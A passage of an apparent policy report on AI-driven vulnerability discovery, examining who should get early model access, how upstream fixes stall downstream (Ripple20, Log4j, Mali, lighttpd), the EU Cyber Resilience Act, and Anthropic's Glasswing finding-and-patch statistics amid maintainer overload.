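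The 2021 amendment to the Horizon contract combines several of these ideas, but it came 22 years after the original, and the Post Office was still extending the agreement four years later. This is one difficult case, and the same terms might have worked much better from the start.

### Have IT-services firms received the strongest models?

None of the companies that Anthropic named at the launch of Glasswing was a large outsourcing contractor, although several run cloud services for other organisations. In May 2026, Business Today's *Indian government, tech firm join forces to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Indian firms Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) would probably get access to Mythos Preview. Both were expected to test their own software, and Infosys was to try writing security fixes with the model. The report described plans and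 gave no results from customers' systems.

Other agreements between AI companies and contractors cover ordinary models. TCS announced in June that it would give Claude assistants to 50,000 employees, and Infosys had agreed in February to develop industry uses with Anthropic, according to HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms*. Anthropic has a similar partnership with Cognizant. These agreements may well help contractors maintain old code, but they don't include early access to a restricted cyber model.

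Accenture is a founding partner in Anthropic's October programme for infrastructure operators. If Anthropic and the customers agreed, it could bring a strong model to customers that would never qualify for one themselves.

Relying on a foreign contractor adds another risk. After the June suspension, an American utility could have regained access to Mythos 5 while the Indian firm that maintained its software was still waiting for it.

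### Reading, testing and rewriting COBOL

AI can find flaws in old code, but it may be more valuable for working out what the code does. When a system's designers have retired, somebody has to understand it before repairing it.

Morgan Stanley built a tool called DevGen.AI that turns old code into plain-English specifications, which its engineers can use to write a modern version. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the tool had reviewed nine million lines since January and, by the bank's estimate, had saved developers 280,000 hours. That is nearly two minutes a line, which is plausible for undocumented code but does not measure the specifications' accuracy. Morgan Stanley owns the code, so it did not need a contractor's permission.

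AI companies promise tools that can rebuild legacy code as well as explain it. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that its coding tool could help teams modernise COBOL systems in quarters instead of years, and IBM, which earns a lot from the mainframe computers that run COBOL, lost about 13% of its market value that day. The fall is evidence of what investors expected, not of completed projects. Anthropic also listed rebuilding legacy code in memory-safe languages among the defensive uses of Mythos Preview. That would help most with C and assembly language, where programmers manage memory by hand. COBOL programmers seldom do this, so security problems in COBOL systems are more likely to involve who can run a program or which data it accepts.

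Rewriting is difficult because the old program is often the only complete record of the rules. Suppose a COBOL program calculates interest of £4.1279 on an account. Unless the programmer asked for rounding, COBOL drops the extra digits and the program pays £4.12. A new program that rounds to the nearest penny would pay £4.13. Across ten million accounts, about half would receive an extra penny, adding about £50,000 to each interest run.

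An AI model can find such differences by feeding the same inputs to both versions and comparing the outputs, and it can write many more test cases than a small team could. But it can't decide whether dropping the extra digits was a mistake, a legal requirement or something customers have come to rely on. The owner has to decide that, and the contractor's staff may be the only people who remember why the program works that way.

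AI's success at finding security flaws is also weaker evidence about COBOL than about other code, because CyberGym covers only C and C++. But many legacy systems also use C, and models have improved since Morgan Stanley's tool appeared, so the evidence probably understates what models can do now. It does little to show how often an owner can put the result into service without the original contractor.

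### Should the contractor or the owner get access?

A contractor such as Fujitsu has the source code, the test systems and people who know how to release a change. Giving it a strong model could shorten the time between finding and repairing a flaw, without anyone having to renegotiate who controls the code. A large contractor maintains systems for many customers and can train one group of engineers to use the model for all of them. This is the best argument for giving contractors early access, because very few water companies or town councils could build such a team.

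But the contractor's interests can differ from the customer's. The contractor may have to admit that a flaw was its own mistake, and it may charge for the repair. Makgill accused Fujitsu of protecting its investment and intellectual property at the sub-postmasters' expense. If Anthropic or OpenAI gave a contractor excellent tools, the owner might never learn what the tools found.

An owner with its own access could check the contractor's assurances. Young pressed Fujitsu for an investigation of Horizon and told the inquiry he believed nobody had yet done the thorough review he wanted. Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's head in Europe, testified in 2024 that he did not know whether Horizon was reliable (BBC, *Fujitsu boss 'does not know' if Horizon is reliable*). A model that can read millions of lines of code makes an independent review much cheaper. It could also explain the system to a new supplier,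 reducing the loss of know-how that made the Post Office reluctant to switch.

The Post Office had no right to inspect Horizon's core code for most of the system's life, and early access to a model would not have changed that. Owners that have the code can scan it for flaws and press the contractor to fix them, and many could do this with models already on general sale. Other owners first have to get access to the code through their contract.

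For urgent repairs, the contractor usually has the stronger claim to the model, because the owner can't release a fix without the contractor. The owner's claim is based on its need to check the contractor's work and to be able to leave. These are good reasons to share the findings with the owner even when only the contractor uses the model.

### What would settle it

Auditors could find out how many owners are in the Post Office's position. GAO already has a list of 69 American systems, and the British government has assessed 319. For each system, auditors could record who holds a current copy of the source code, who may change it, and whether the contract allows an outside AI model to read it. They could then ask the owner to rebuild the program from its copy and run it on a test machine. An owner that could not do this could not repair the system, whatever rights it had under the contract.

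For systems that pass, a trial could give the same strong model to the contractor's engineers on half of the systems and to the owner's staff or an independent firm on the rest. Auditors would record how many serious flaws each group repaired in live systems within six months, what the repairs cost, any new faults, and any charges for work outside the contract. If the contractors repaired far more flaws and reported what they found, their skills would justify giving them access first. If the other group came close, owners would have much less reason to depend on the contractors.

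The same auditors could test AI rewrites of a few tax or payroll programs by running the old and new versions side by side for a full financial year, since some rules apply only at the year's end. They would need to record how often the two versions disagreed and how often somebody had to ask the original contractor which answer was right.

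## Do fixes reach users? Cases that stalled with third parties

Outsourced code usually has one customer, so once the contractor installs a repair, it has reached everyone who needs it. A repair to shared code takes more steps to reach its users. In the earlier example, a fix to the payment product's copy of libcurl needed a vendor to rebuild the product, a contractor to install it and the bank's managers to approve it. If each step happened on time nine times out of ten, more than a quarter of the affected systems would still miss the deadline, even though the maintainers had done their part.

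Four well-documented cases show how an upstream fix can fail to protect everyone downstream. People who want to serve maintainers first tend to assume that one such fix is enough. The cases are not a random sample, because people rarely investigate fixes that arrive without trouble.

### Ripple20: device makers who did not know they had the code

Treck, a software company in Cincinnati, sells a software library that lets small devices communicate over a network. The library was first released in about 1997, according to Packet Storm's *Ripple20 vulnerabilities will haunt the IoT landscape for years to come*. The Israeli security company JSOF found 19 flaws in it and published them on 16 June 2020 under the name Ripple20, according to Forescout's *Ripple20 vulnerability*. The next day, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore rated four of them critical and told device makers to update to version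 6.0.1.67 or later (*Critical Vulnerabilities in Treck TCP/IP stack software*, 2020).

Treck quickly repaired its software library. Dark Reading's *Ripple20's Effects Will Impact IoT Cybersecurity for Years to Come* called that the easier part, because many device makers struggled to install the patch. Others did not know they needed it. Some had bought the library inside another company's software, and Packet Storm noted that the library's name did not appear in their lists of components.

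A manufacturer that searched its records for "Treck" could easily have missed the code, which JSOF found might also be called Net+ OS, Quadnet, GHNET v2 or Kwiknet. In the 1990s Treck had worked with a Japanese company, Elmic Systems. After they separated, each developed its own branch and sold it in different countries, with no contact between them.

JSOF also had trouble tracing the affected companies, for legal and logistical reasons, according to Tenable's *Ripple20 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in Treck TCP/IP Libraries Disclosed*. It got round this with help from the security company Forescout, which holds a large collection of data on how devices behave on a network. TechCentral.ie's *Critical flaws in embedded TCP/IP library impact millions of IoT devices* reports that the researchers searched this data for the library's characteristic network traffic to identify products without the makers'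 records.

Some of the makers had gone out of business. The owner of one of their devices could only isolate it or replace it.

### Log4j: owners who could not find their copies

Log4j records events in Java programs, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 they accepted a feature from a user. Nobody noticed that it would let attackers run their own code on a server by getting a piece of text into its log.

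The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents. Its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports that an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told Apache about a flaw in Log4j on 24 November 2021. Apache's developers were discussing a repair in public by 29 November, added it to the code on 5 December and tagged a near-final version the next day. On 9 December a Chinese security company used the messaging service WeChat to post a partly hidden screenshot of a working attack. Apache released the repaired version, 2.15.0, on 10 December, earlier than it had planned.

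Apache had no list of Log4j's users, so vendors and owners had to find the copies themselves, many of them inside other components. Owners of bought products often had to wait for the vendor. In the meantime, security teams deleted the vulnerable file, blocked suspicious traffic or disconnected machines. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, roughly a year's work for 18 people. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three more fixed versions in December, so anyone who had upgraded promptly had to upgrade again.

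Software bills of materials (SBOMs) should have helped, but none of the SBOM users that the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to had found vulnerable copies through an SBOM. The tools have improved since 2022.

The Log4j flaw did less damage than many experts had predicted. When the Board finished its review, it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, though it warned that few organisations collected the data needed to tell. It called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

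Recent figures support that forecast. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* counted nearly 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025 from Maven Central, the main Java registry. About 13% of them, or 40 million, were of versions with the original flaw. Among the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% to 29%. About 95% of the vulnerable components that developers downloaded already had a safer version. Sonatype blames the continued use of flawed versions on developers who never revisit a component once the program works, and on transitive dependencies that nobody is responsible for.

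Downloads are an imperfect measure, because an automated build system may fetch the same file many times a day. Orca Security, a cloud security vendor, reported in 2026 that 46.2% of organisations in its data were still exposed. That figure probably overstates the problem, because an organisation with one forgotten copy would presumably count. According to Sonatype, 87% of downloads were free of the original flaw. One upstream repair therefore protected most downloads, but it left tens of millions a year unprotected.

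### Mali: phones that waited for Arm's repair

Arm designs the Mali graphics processors in many Android phones and writes their driver, the software that lets the phone use them. In June and July 2022 Jann Horn, of Google's Project Zero, found five exploitable flaws in the driver within three weeks. The worst could have let someone who could run code inside an ordinary app take over the whole phone.

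Horn's colleague Beer (2022) reports that Arm repaired the flaws in July and August, listed them on its website and published the repaired source code. Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing its own reports between late August and mid-September. In November the team found that all its test devices with Mali processors were still vulnerable and that no phone maker's security bulletin had mentioned the flaws.

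The affected companies included Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google, which makes the Pixel. Google replied that it was testing Arm's fix, would deliver it within weeks and would require other Android phone makers to take it, according to Packet Storm's *Google Says Google Should Do A Better Job Of Patching Android Devices*. For about two months, attackers could read both the repaired code and a detailed account of the flaws, while phone owners had no update to install. Some attackers may already have known about the flaws, since several sources told Beer that they had been on sale in the market for unpublished vulnerabilities.

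Arm fixed another Mali flaw on 7 October 2022, and a Pixel update appears to have included the repair about 90 days later, in January 2023. GitHub Security Lab, which had reported the flaw, found no mention of it in that month's bulletin.

### lighttpd: a repair without a label

lighttpd is a small open-source web server for devices with little memory. Its developers repaired a memory error in August 2018, in version 1.4.51, and researchers at the security company VDOO described the flaw publicly that November. Nobody obtained a CVE for it.

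American Megatrends (AMI) uses lighttpd in its MegaRAC firmware, which runs on a small separate computer inside a server and lets administrators control the server remotely. AMI's developers did not adopt lighttpd's repaired version. In April 2024 the firmware security company Binarly found the old code in servers from Intel and Lenovo. Binarly's *How an Old Bug in Lighttpd Gained New Life in AMI BMC* (2024) reports that the Intel server went on sale with the flaw a few years after lighttpd's developers had fixed it.

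Both companies declined to update the servers because they no longer supported them. Intel even listed itself as "not affected", saying that its only vulnerable device was out of support. The CERT Coordination Center's *Use-after-free vulnerability in lighttpd version 1.4.50 and earlier* (2024) corrected this, stating that Intel's products were affected and that their owners should replace them.

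The missing CVE explains much of the delay. According to the CERT Coordination Center, many organisations wait for one before installing a security fix. The lighttpd flaw did not get one, CVE-2018-25103, until 2024. lighttpd's developers consider the flaw very hard to exploit usefully, and Binarly sells the kind of scanner that found it, so the case is better evidence of how firmware misses updates than of serious danger from this bug.

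### Fixes that never leave the project

In the first four cases, the maintainer released a fix and somebody else failed to pass it on. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, studies what he calls backport gaps, where a fix reaches a project's main branch but not its latest release.

Nisimi told Bressers in November 2026 that his automated scans had produced results "in the thousands". Many were presumably minor flaws, but he said that some were serious and some affected popular projects. The maintainers generally knew they were fixing a security problem. The note attached to the change often cited a security advisory number. Nisimi found the most severe cases by searching for these numbers, and an attacker could do the same.

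He attributes the gaps mostly to a shortage of engineering time. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so one of them has to decide where each repair should go. Small teams tend to spend their time on features instead. Some set up a label to trigger backports but forget to apply it, and others have automation that does not work properly. Similar problems may explain why most of the completed fixes in GitHub and Microsoft's pilot were still waiting for an official release.

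### Less time between a fix and an attack

Skilled attackers have long studied patches, so Google Project Zero (2019) treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has marked it as a security fix. In 2022, attackers reverse engineered updates from the software company VMware within 48 hours of release, according to a US government directive cited by the Cyber Safety Review Board. Beer reports his colleague Maddie Stone's estimate that about half of the previously unknown flaws seen in attacks in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

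Log4j may be an example. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose, but could not confirm, that the WeChat post came from someone who had studied Apache's near-final version. One technology company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable servers within two hours of the flaw becoming public.

Attackers used to have to choose which patches were worth a few days of an expert's time. With AI, a program can now read every change to thousands of projects and pick out the ones that look like security repairs, much as Nisimi's does. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy. He thinks that AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks, that this makes secrecy before a release less effective, and that projects need to repair and release faster.

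Project Zero, by contrast, argued in the past that publishing an unfixed flaw seldom helps attackers much, because a flaw is normally only one link in a longer chain and the rest takes substantial work. AI makes that work easier but doesn't remove the need for it, and the downloadable model Kimi K3 did poorly at writing complete exploits. Delay has probably become most dangerous for flaws that need no chain, like Log4j's.

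Delays in delivering fixes complicate the case for helping maintainers. If an AI company helps 500 projects publish repairs, it also shows attackers 500 places to look, and users who update slowly are more exposed than before. Leaving the flaws alone would be no safer, since other people's models can find them too. A programme that speeds up repairs upstream therefore has good reason to prepare the packagers and device makers who have to deliver them.

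### Whom early access would have had to reach

| Case | Maintainer's fix | Where it stopped | Who needed help next | What AI could do for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple20 | By June 2020 | Device makers | Device makers, and owners of devices whose makers had closed | Recognise Treck's code in firmware, whatever its name |
| Log4j | 10 December 2021 | Vendors and owners | Vendors and owners | Find buried copies and test upgrades |
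| Mali | July and August 2022 | Phone makers, including Google | Phone makers | Merge Arm's driver and test it on each model |
| lighttpd | August 2018 | AMI, then Intel and Lenovo | AMI | Spot a security repair among ordinary changes |
| Backport gaps | On the main branch | The project itself | Maintainers | Prepare and test the missing backports |

The last row is the only case in which the maintainer most needed help to get a finished fix to users. Giving Treck or Arm a stronger model in 2020 or 2022 would have produced more fixes, but the same device makers would have missed them. The device makers needed to recognise known code and adapt a known fix, which models on general sale can probably do. They did not need a model that could discover unknown flaws.

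Log4j is the one case where giving a model to maintainers might have prevented the whole problem, because a flaw caught before release needs no fix delivered to users. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have caught the flaw when the new feature arrived in 2013. The volunteers had nobody to do that review, and Apache's developers said that automated tests would have missed the flaw. A maintainer who can ask a strong model to review each contribution now has something close to that reviewer.

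For code already in use, the Board found that even if the developers had discovered the flaw earlier, everyone downstream would still have had to respond as they did. Keeping the discovery quiet might have avoided the rush before Christmas, but Apache thought Log4j was too widely used for a flaw in it to stay secret.

For the old Intel and Lenovo servers, the obstacle was a decision to end support. AI might lower the cost of supporting old products, but it cannot make a company support them.

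### Project Zero's early notice

Project Zero's first response was to warn people downstream sooner. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, from 29 July 2025, the team would publish a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice identifies the company or project that received the report and the affected product, and gives the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. Google's Big Sleep adopted the same trial.

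Willis explained that the team had been studying chips and their drivers, where the upstream delay was especially long. A phone maker that saw a notice about the Mali driver could set aside engineers before Arm's fix arrived. The notices also let outsiders measure how long a fix takes to reach a device.

Google Project Zero makes the notice public because it objects to sharing its reports under embargo, and by default it refuses requests from affected companies to see them early. It says that such sharing had led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Commercial services such as Lightwell face the same objections.

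Of the four cases, notices would have helped most with lighttpd, where a dated public entry could have partly substituted for a CVE. For Mali they would have provided extra warning, but phone makers had already ignored Arm's own public notice. A manufacturer that did not know it was using Treck's code would have had no reason to pay attention to a notice about it.

Willis expected that the notice would not materially help attackers, calling it "an alert, not a blueprint". That was a reasonable judgement in 2025. But an attacker with an AI agent can use a notice about a small video-decoding library to narrow the search to a few thousand lines of code, whereas a notice about Windows is no help. As models improve, Project Zero may have to make its notices for small components vaguer, or drop them. Its planned 30-day deadline would shorten the period in which attackers can use the notices.

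### The Cyber Resilience Act

A notice relies on companies choosing to act, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places legal duties on anyone who sells a product containing software on the EU market. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027.

The Act deals with several of these failures. Manufacturers must draw up an SBOM for each product, which should make it harder to sell a device without knowing that it contains Treck's code. However, the SBOM has to cover only top-level dependencies, so it could still omit code inside another supplier's component. Manufacturers must also take care that the components they use, including open-source ones that nobody sells, do not make the product insecure.

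A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must repair its own product (Hannes Snellman, *Obligations of Economic Operators*). If it has written a repair, it must also share the code with the maintainer where appropriate (Sorena, *Cyber Resilience Act*). These duties should mean fewer private fixes that never reach the maintainer, but they may also send maintainers more duplicate reports. The duty to repair the product matters more for the cases here, because it would have applied directly to the phone makers that were slow to adopt Arm's fix.

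Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product and normally lasts at least five years. If this rule had covered Intel's server, which went on sale a few years after 2018, Intel would probably still have owed its customers a fix in 2024, but owners of older machines would have gained nothing. The support rules apply to products that reach the market from December 2027, so they will not help hospitals with equipment already on the ward either.

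One part of the Act is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a repair or other remedy becomes available

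The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, and the response team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but the duty to handle vulnerabilities ends. The maker of an obsolete server may therefore have to tell the authorities that attackers are breaking into it, but not have to fix it. Manufacturers that don't report may also face little penalty for now, as ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* reads the Act's fines as applying only from December 2027.

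The reporting requirement applies only once somebody has evidence of an attack. It would have covered many products during the Log4j crisis, but it would not have forced AMI to notice a six-year-old fix for a flaw that nobody was known to have exploited.

Open-source developers have fewer duties under the Act. Someone who contributes code to a project they are not responsible for has none, and accepting donations without seeking a profit does not count as selling. Foundations and other organisations that give sustained support to software meant for commercial use are "open-source software stewards" and face lighter rules. Their duty to report exploited flaws begins on 11 December 2027, according to ENISA.

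This puts most of the burden on the companies that sell the finished product, where three of the four fixes stopped. It does little about backport gaps in volunteer projects, or about a program that a bank writes for its own use with an old copy of Log4j, since the bank does not put that program on the market.

### Following repairs down to devices

Project Zero's reports lead to upstream fixes more reliably than they protect downstream users. By July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws under a disclosure deadline and published only 95 of them without a patch available. Most of its reports go to large, well-staffed companies, so volunteer projects would probably do worse. But for the vendors it reports to, getting a fix written is usually not the problem.

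Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* also has a column for the date when the first known user's device received each repair. On 3 November 2026 the page listed 57 repaired flaws for the year, and only 11 had a date in that column. All 11 were in software whose developer also releases the updates, including Windows and Oracle's VirtualBox, and each time the first device was protected on the day of the fix. The developers of FreeType, a library that draws text on screens, repaired four flaws in four days or less, but the column is marked "Unknown" for all four.

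An unknown date means that even a well-funded team has trouble following a fix downstream, not that nobody got it. Many of Apple's flaws have the same entry. In one case the team did trace, reported in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, the fix for a Samsung flaw was made on 7 October and reached its first known phone, an S24 Ultra, three weeks later. Six of the 2026 reports had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products.

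A larger study could fill in that column. Researchers could take 200 recent repairs to shared components, such as those from Patch the Planet, and for each repair find ten products that use the component, spread across Linux distributions, phones, server firmware, hospital equipment and commercial applications. They would check each product's updates for the repaired code after 30, 90 and 180 days. Firmware scanning like Binarly's could do much of this without the manufacturers' help. The researchers would also need to estimate how many owners had installed the updates.

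For a random half of the repairs, an AI company would offer the packagers and manufacturers a model and an engineer to help them find the component, merge the fix and test it. If those repairs reached users much sooner, early access should include the companies downstream. If most products in the other half were up to date within 30 days without this help, the money would do more good if it went to maintainers.

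Testers could use the same 200 repairs to measure the risk created by delay. Working on isolated machines, they would give several models the code before and after each repair, with no description of the flaw, and record how long the models took to produce a working attack. If the models typically took a day and the repairs took a year to reach hospital equipment, hospitals would benefit more from faster delivery of the fixes they are already missing than from another hundred upstream fixes.

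## Is the shortage one of AI access or of people to make repairs?

Packagers and device makers can pass on a fix only after somebody has written it, and most of the flaws that AI finds in open-source code have no fix yet. Sceptics of early access think AI companies are supplying the wrong thing. A new user of a strong model can produce dozens of reports in an afternoon, while the number of people who can confirm and repair flaws in a project hardly changes. They argue that wider access lengthens the queue and makes serious reports more likely to wait behind trivial ones.

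Caswell (2026), in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, argues that skilled people who can investigate AI's findings and act on them matter more than ever. He runs OpenSSL, so he would have to find those people. Anthropic acknowledged the same problem in May, weeks into Project Glasswing, when it wrote that finding flaws had become easy and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

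### Anthropic's findings from May to November

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source code. A candidate is a suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. The May figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard as of 22 May and from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The later figures come from Anthropic's November update.

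| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 93 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 1,611 | 7,349 | 245 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

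The security firms more than tripled the number of findings they had checked. But Anthropic's models produced candidate findings over three times as fast as the firms could check them, so the number left unchecked grew from about 21,100 to 31,600.

Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. The dashboard listed 421 patches in early September, so the pace was much the same before and after that date, even though the number of reports tripled over the whole period. This is what one would expect if maintainers' time sets the limit. At this rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 outstanding flaws, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more.

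Maintainers have also become less likely to reply. The share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. The true fall is probably smaller, because some recent reports had had little time to get an answer.

Findings also wait at Anthropic between being checked and being reported. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports on these had gone to maintainers. Another 3,225 reports went out without an independent check, many of them to maintainers who had asked for all findings. Some confirmed findings were duplicates or bugs that a project would not bother to fix, but Anthropic says it is also holding back many real ones because it lacks capacity.

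The two columns are not perfectly comparable. Anthropic says that in November it stopped counting reports that duplicated its other findings, which lowered the totals for reported and acknowledged flaws. Without that change, the ratio of patches to reports would be even lower.

### Three counts of the fixes

Critics usually cite a smaller number of fixes, 217, from Anthropic's public ledger. When Anthropic logs a finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. It hides the project's name and the type of flaw until the disclosure window closes. Once it publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, so Anthropic cannot quietly rewrite a finding.

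Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, counted the entries marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's figures for the rest: 4,866 had been reported but not marked as fixed, 193 had not yet been reported, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn.

The fixed and reported entries add up to 5,083, almost exactly the number of reports on the dashboard. The two sources therefore seem to cover the same reports, and about 400 flaws listed as patched on the dashboard are probably marked "reported" in the ledger.

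Part of the difference is timing, because Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, but this explains less than half of it. The dashboard already showed 421 patches by 8 September, eight weeks before the November update, so the wait should have ended for nearly all of them, yet the ledger still had only 217. In September, Garrity (2026) pointed out a similar mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and suspected that Anthropic was not reviewing the ledger properly. He also noted that Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk.

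VulnCheck keeps a third count, of the CVEs it can attribute to Anthropic. Garrity searches CVE records, GitHub's security advisories, Linux kernel changes and the ledger, and had found 442 by November.

| Count, early November 2026 | Total | What it leaves out or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries marked as fixed | 217 | Several hundred patches that Anthropic already knows about |
| Patched flaws on the dashboard | 629 | Patches that Anthropic has not matched to a report |
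| VulnCheck's CVEs | 442 | Fixes that never got a CVE; it can also count one finding twice |

A CVE does not prove that anyone has fixed the flaw, and many fixed flaws never get one. Anthropic's own list also gives two CVEs for a single finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. The dashboard's 629 is the best of the three figures for judging how much maintainers have repaired. It is nearly three times the critics' figure but only 12% of the reports, and it does not measure whether users have installed the patches.

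### VulnCheck's criticisms

VulnCheck's November analysis called the results "a staggering failure". It compared the nearly 12,000 findings Anthropic added in two months with a rise of 15 in the number of fixes. The 15 comes from the ledger, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over roughly the same period, so the comparison understates the repairs about fourteenfold. Still, 208 patches is far fewer than the nearly 12,000 new candidates.

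The number of duplicates in the ledger jumped from 2 to 1,670 (Garrity's text gives 1,654) when Anthropic cleaned up its records. Garrity also took this jump as proof that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic holds on to them. But the ledger defines a duplicate as an entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings, so the cleanup seems the more likely cause.

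Other people sometimes find flaws before Anthropic does, though on a smaller scale. In September Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company Aisle had reported, with a fix, well before Anthropic did.

His doubts about quality are better founded. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of checked findings are real, but that share includes duplicates and bugs maintainers will probably leave alone. It measures whether a security firm could confirm the bug, while maintainers care more about whether it needs fixing. Of the findings that both had rated by September, Claude judged 91.5% to be high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A team that trusted Claude's labels would have treated nearly twice as many reports as urgent as the maintainers did.

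VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs. That is weak evidence either way, because the flaws may be of little use to attackers or the maintainers may have repaired them in time.

### Anthropic's reasons for the low counts

In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons why the count was low: most reports were still inside the 90-day disclosure window, maintainers had too much to do, and some maintainers patch without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches itself, using Claude.

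The first reason, the 90-day window, no longer explains much of the gap. The window had closed by 20 August for every report sent before the May update. Early in September the dashboard showed 421 patches in total. Even if all of them had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, almost three-quarters of those flaws would have had no known patch. Some needed none, since most of the early reports were unchecked and a few will have been wrong or duplicates.

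Silent patches must exist, but nobody knows how many. The repaired share would reach half only if there were about 1,900 of them, three times as many as Anthropic has found. Anthropic is actively looking for them, so it seems unlikely to have missed that many.

Overload is the reason that has held up best. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic now promises in its disclosure policy not to send a project a large batch of reports without first trying to agree on a pace. The shorter deadlines that begin in January will make that promise harder to keep, because a maintainer who agrees to take five reports a month may have only 30 days to fix each serious one.

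In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also disputed the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

The ledger partly addresses his point, since anyone can compare a published finding with its earlier hash. But in November more than 30,000 candidates had no entry, and a hash shows only that Anthropic recorded something on a certain date, not that the flaw is real. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, which would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to totals. It could publish how long patches take for projects of different sizes without naming any of them.

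### What maintainers say about their workload

curl offers the fullest account of what a batch of AI findings looks like on arrival. VulnCheck's analysis covered the 34 OSS Scanner reports that curl had published by then: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were vulnerabilities of low severity, and nine were still waiting for a verdict. Stenberg has since published the verdicts on all 45.

| curl's verdict, 18 November 2026 | Reports |
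|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem, but only five described a security flaw. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Some of the difference is because curl has recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Thirteen days after the email arrived, 11 of the bugs were still open. Stenberg finds AI reports far too long whatever the problem, and he may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this trivial.

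curl's workload has changed enormously in a year. In Stenberg (2025), *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, a security team of seven was handling three or four reports a week. In October 2026, Stenberg's weekly note, *Daniel's week*, described about ten a day arriving over a weekend and the days after it, roughly twenty times the old rate. He had set aside a Saturday to catch up and spent most of the following week sorting, fixing and dismissing reports. By then curl had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. That was a bad week and probably not an average one.

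The flood of reports has already changed how curl handles flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. The team had quickly judged over 90% of submissions in recent years to be below high severity, and it hopes outsiders will help assess them. Stenberg admits that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to use the minor flaws, and he sees no way to avoid this. He doesn't expect each report to take less work.

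Other projects report similar growth. Poireault reported that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linux receives the duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about. The Erlang programming language, which many telephone and messaging systems use, had one reported CVE in January and 80 in August, according to *Our self() Defense* (Janowski, 2026).

Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. People on projects with more than 50 contributors judged close to a third of incoming code changes to be low-quality or AI-generated, and maintainers of these projects named burnout as their main worry. The sample is small, the shares are guesses, and the question was about code changes, not flaw reports, but the same maintainers usually deal with both.

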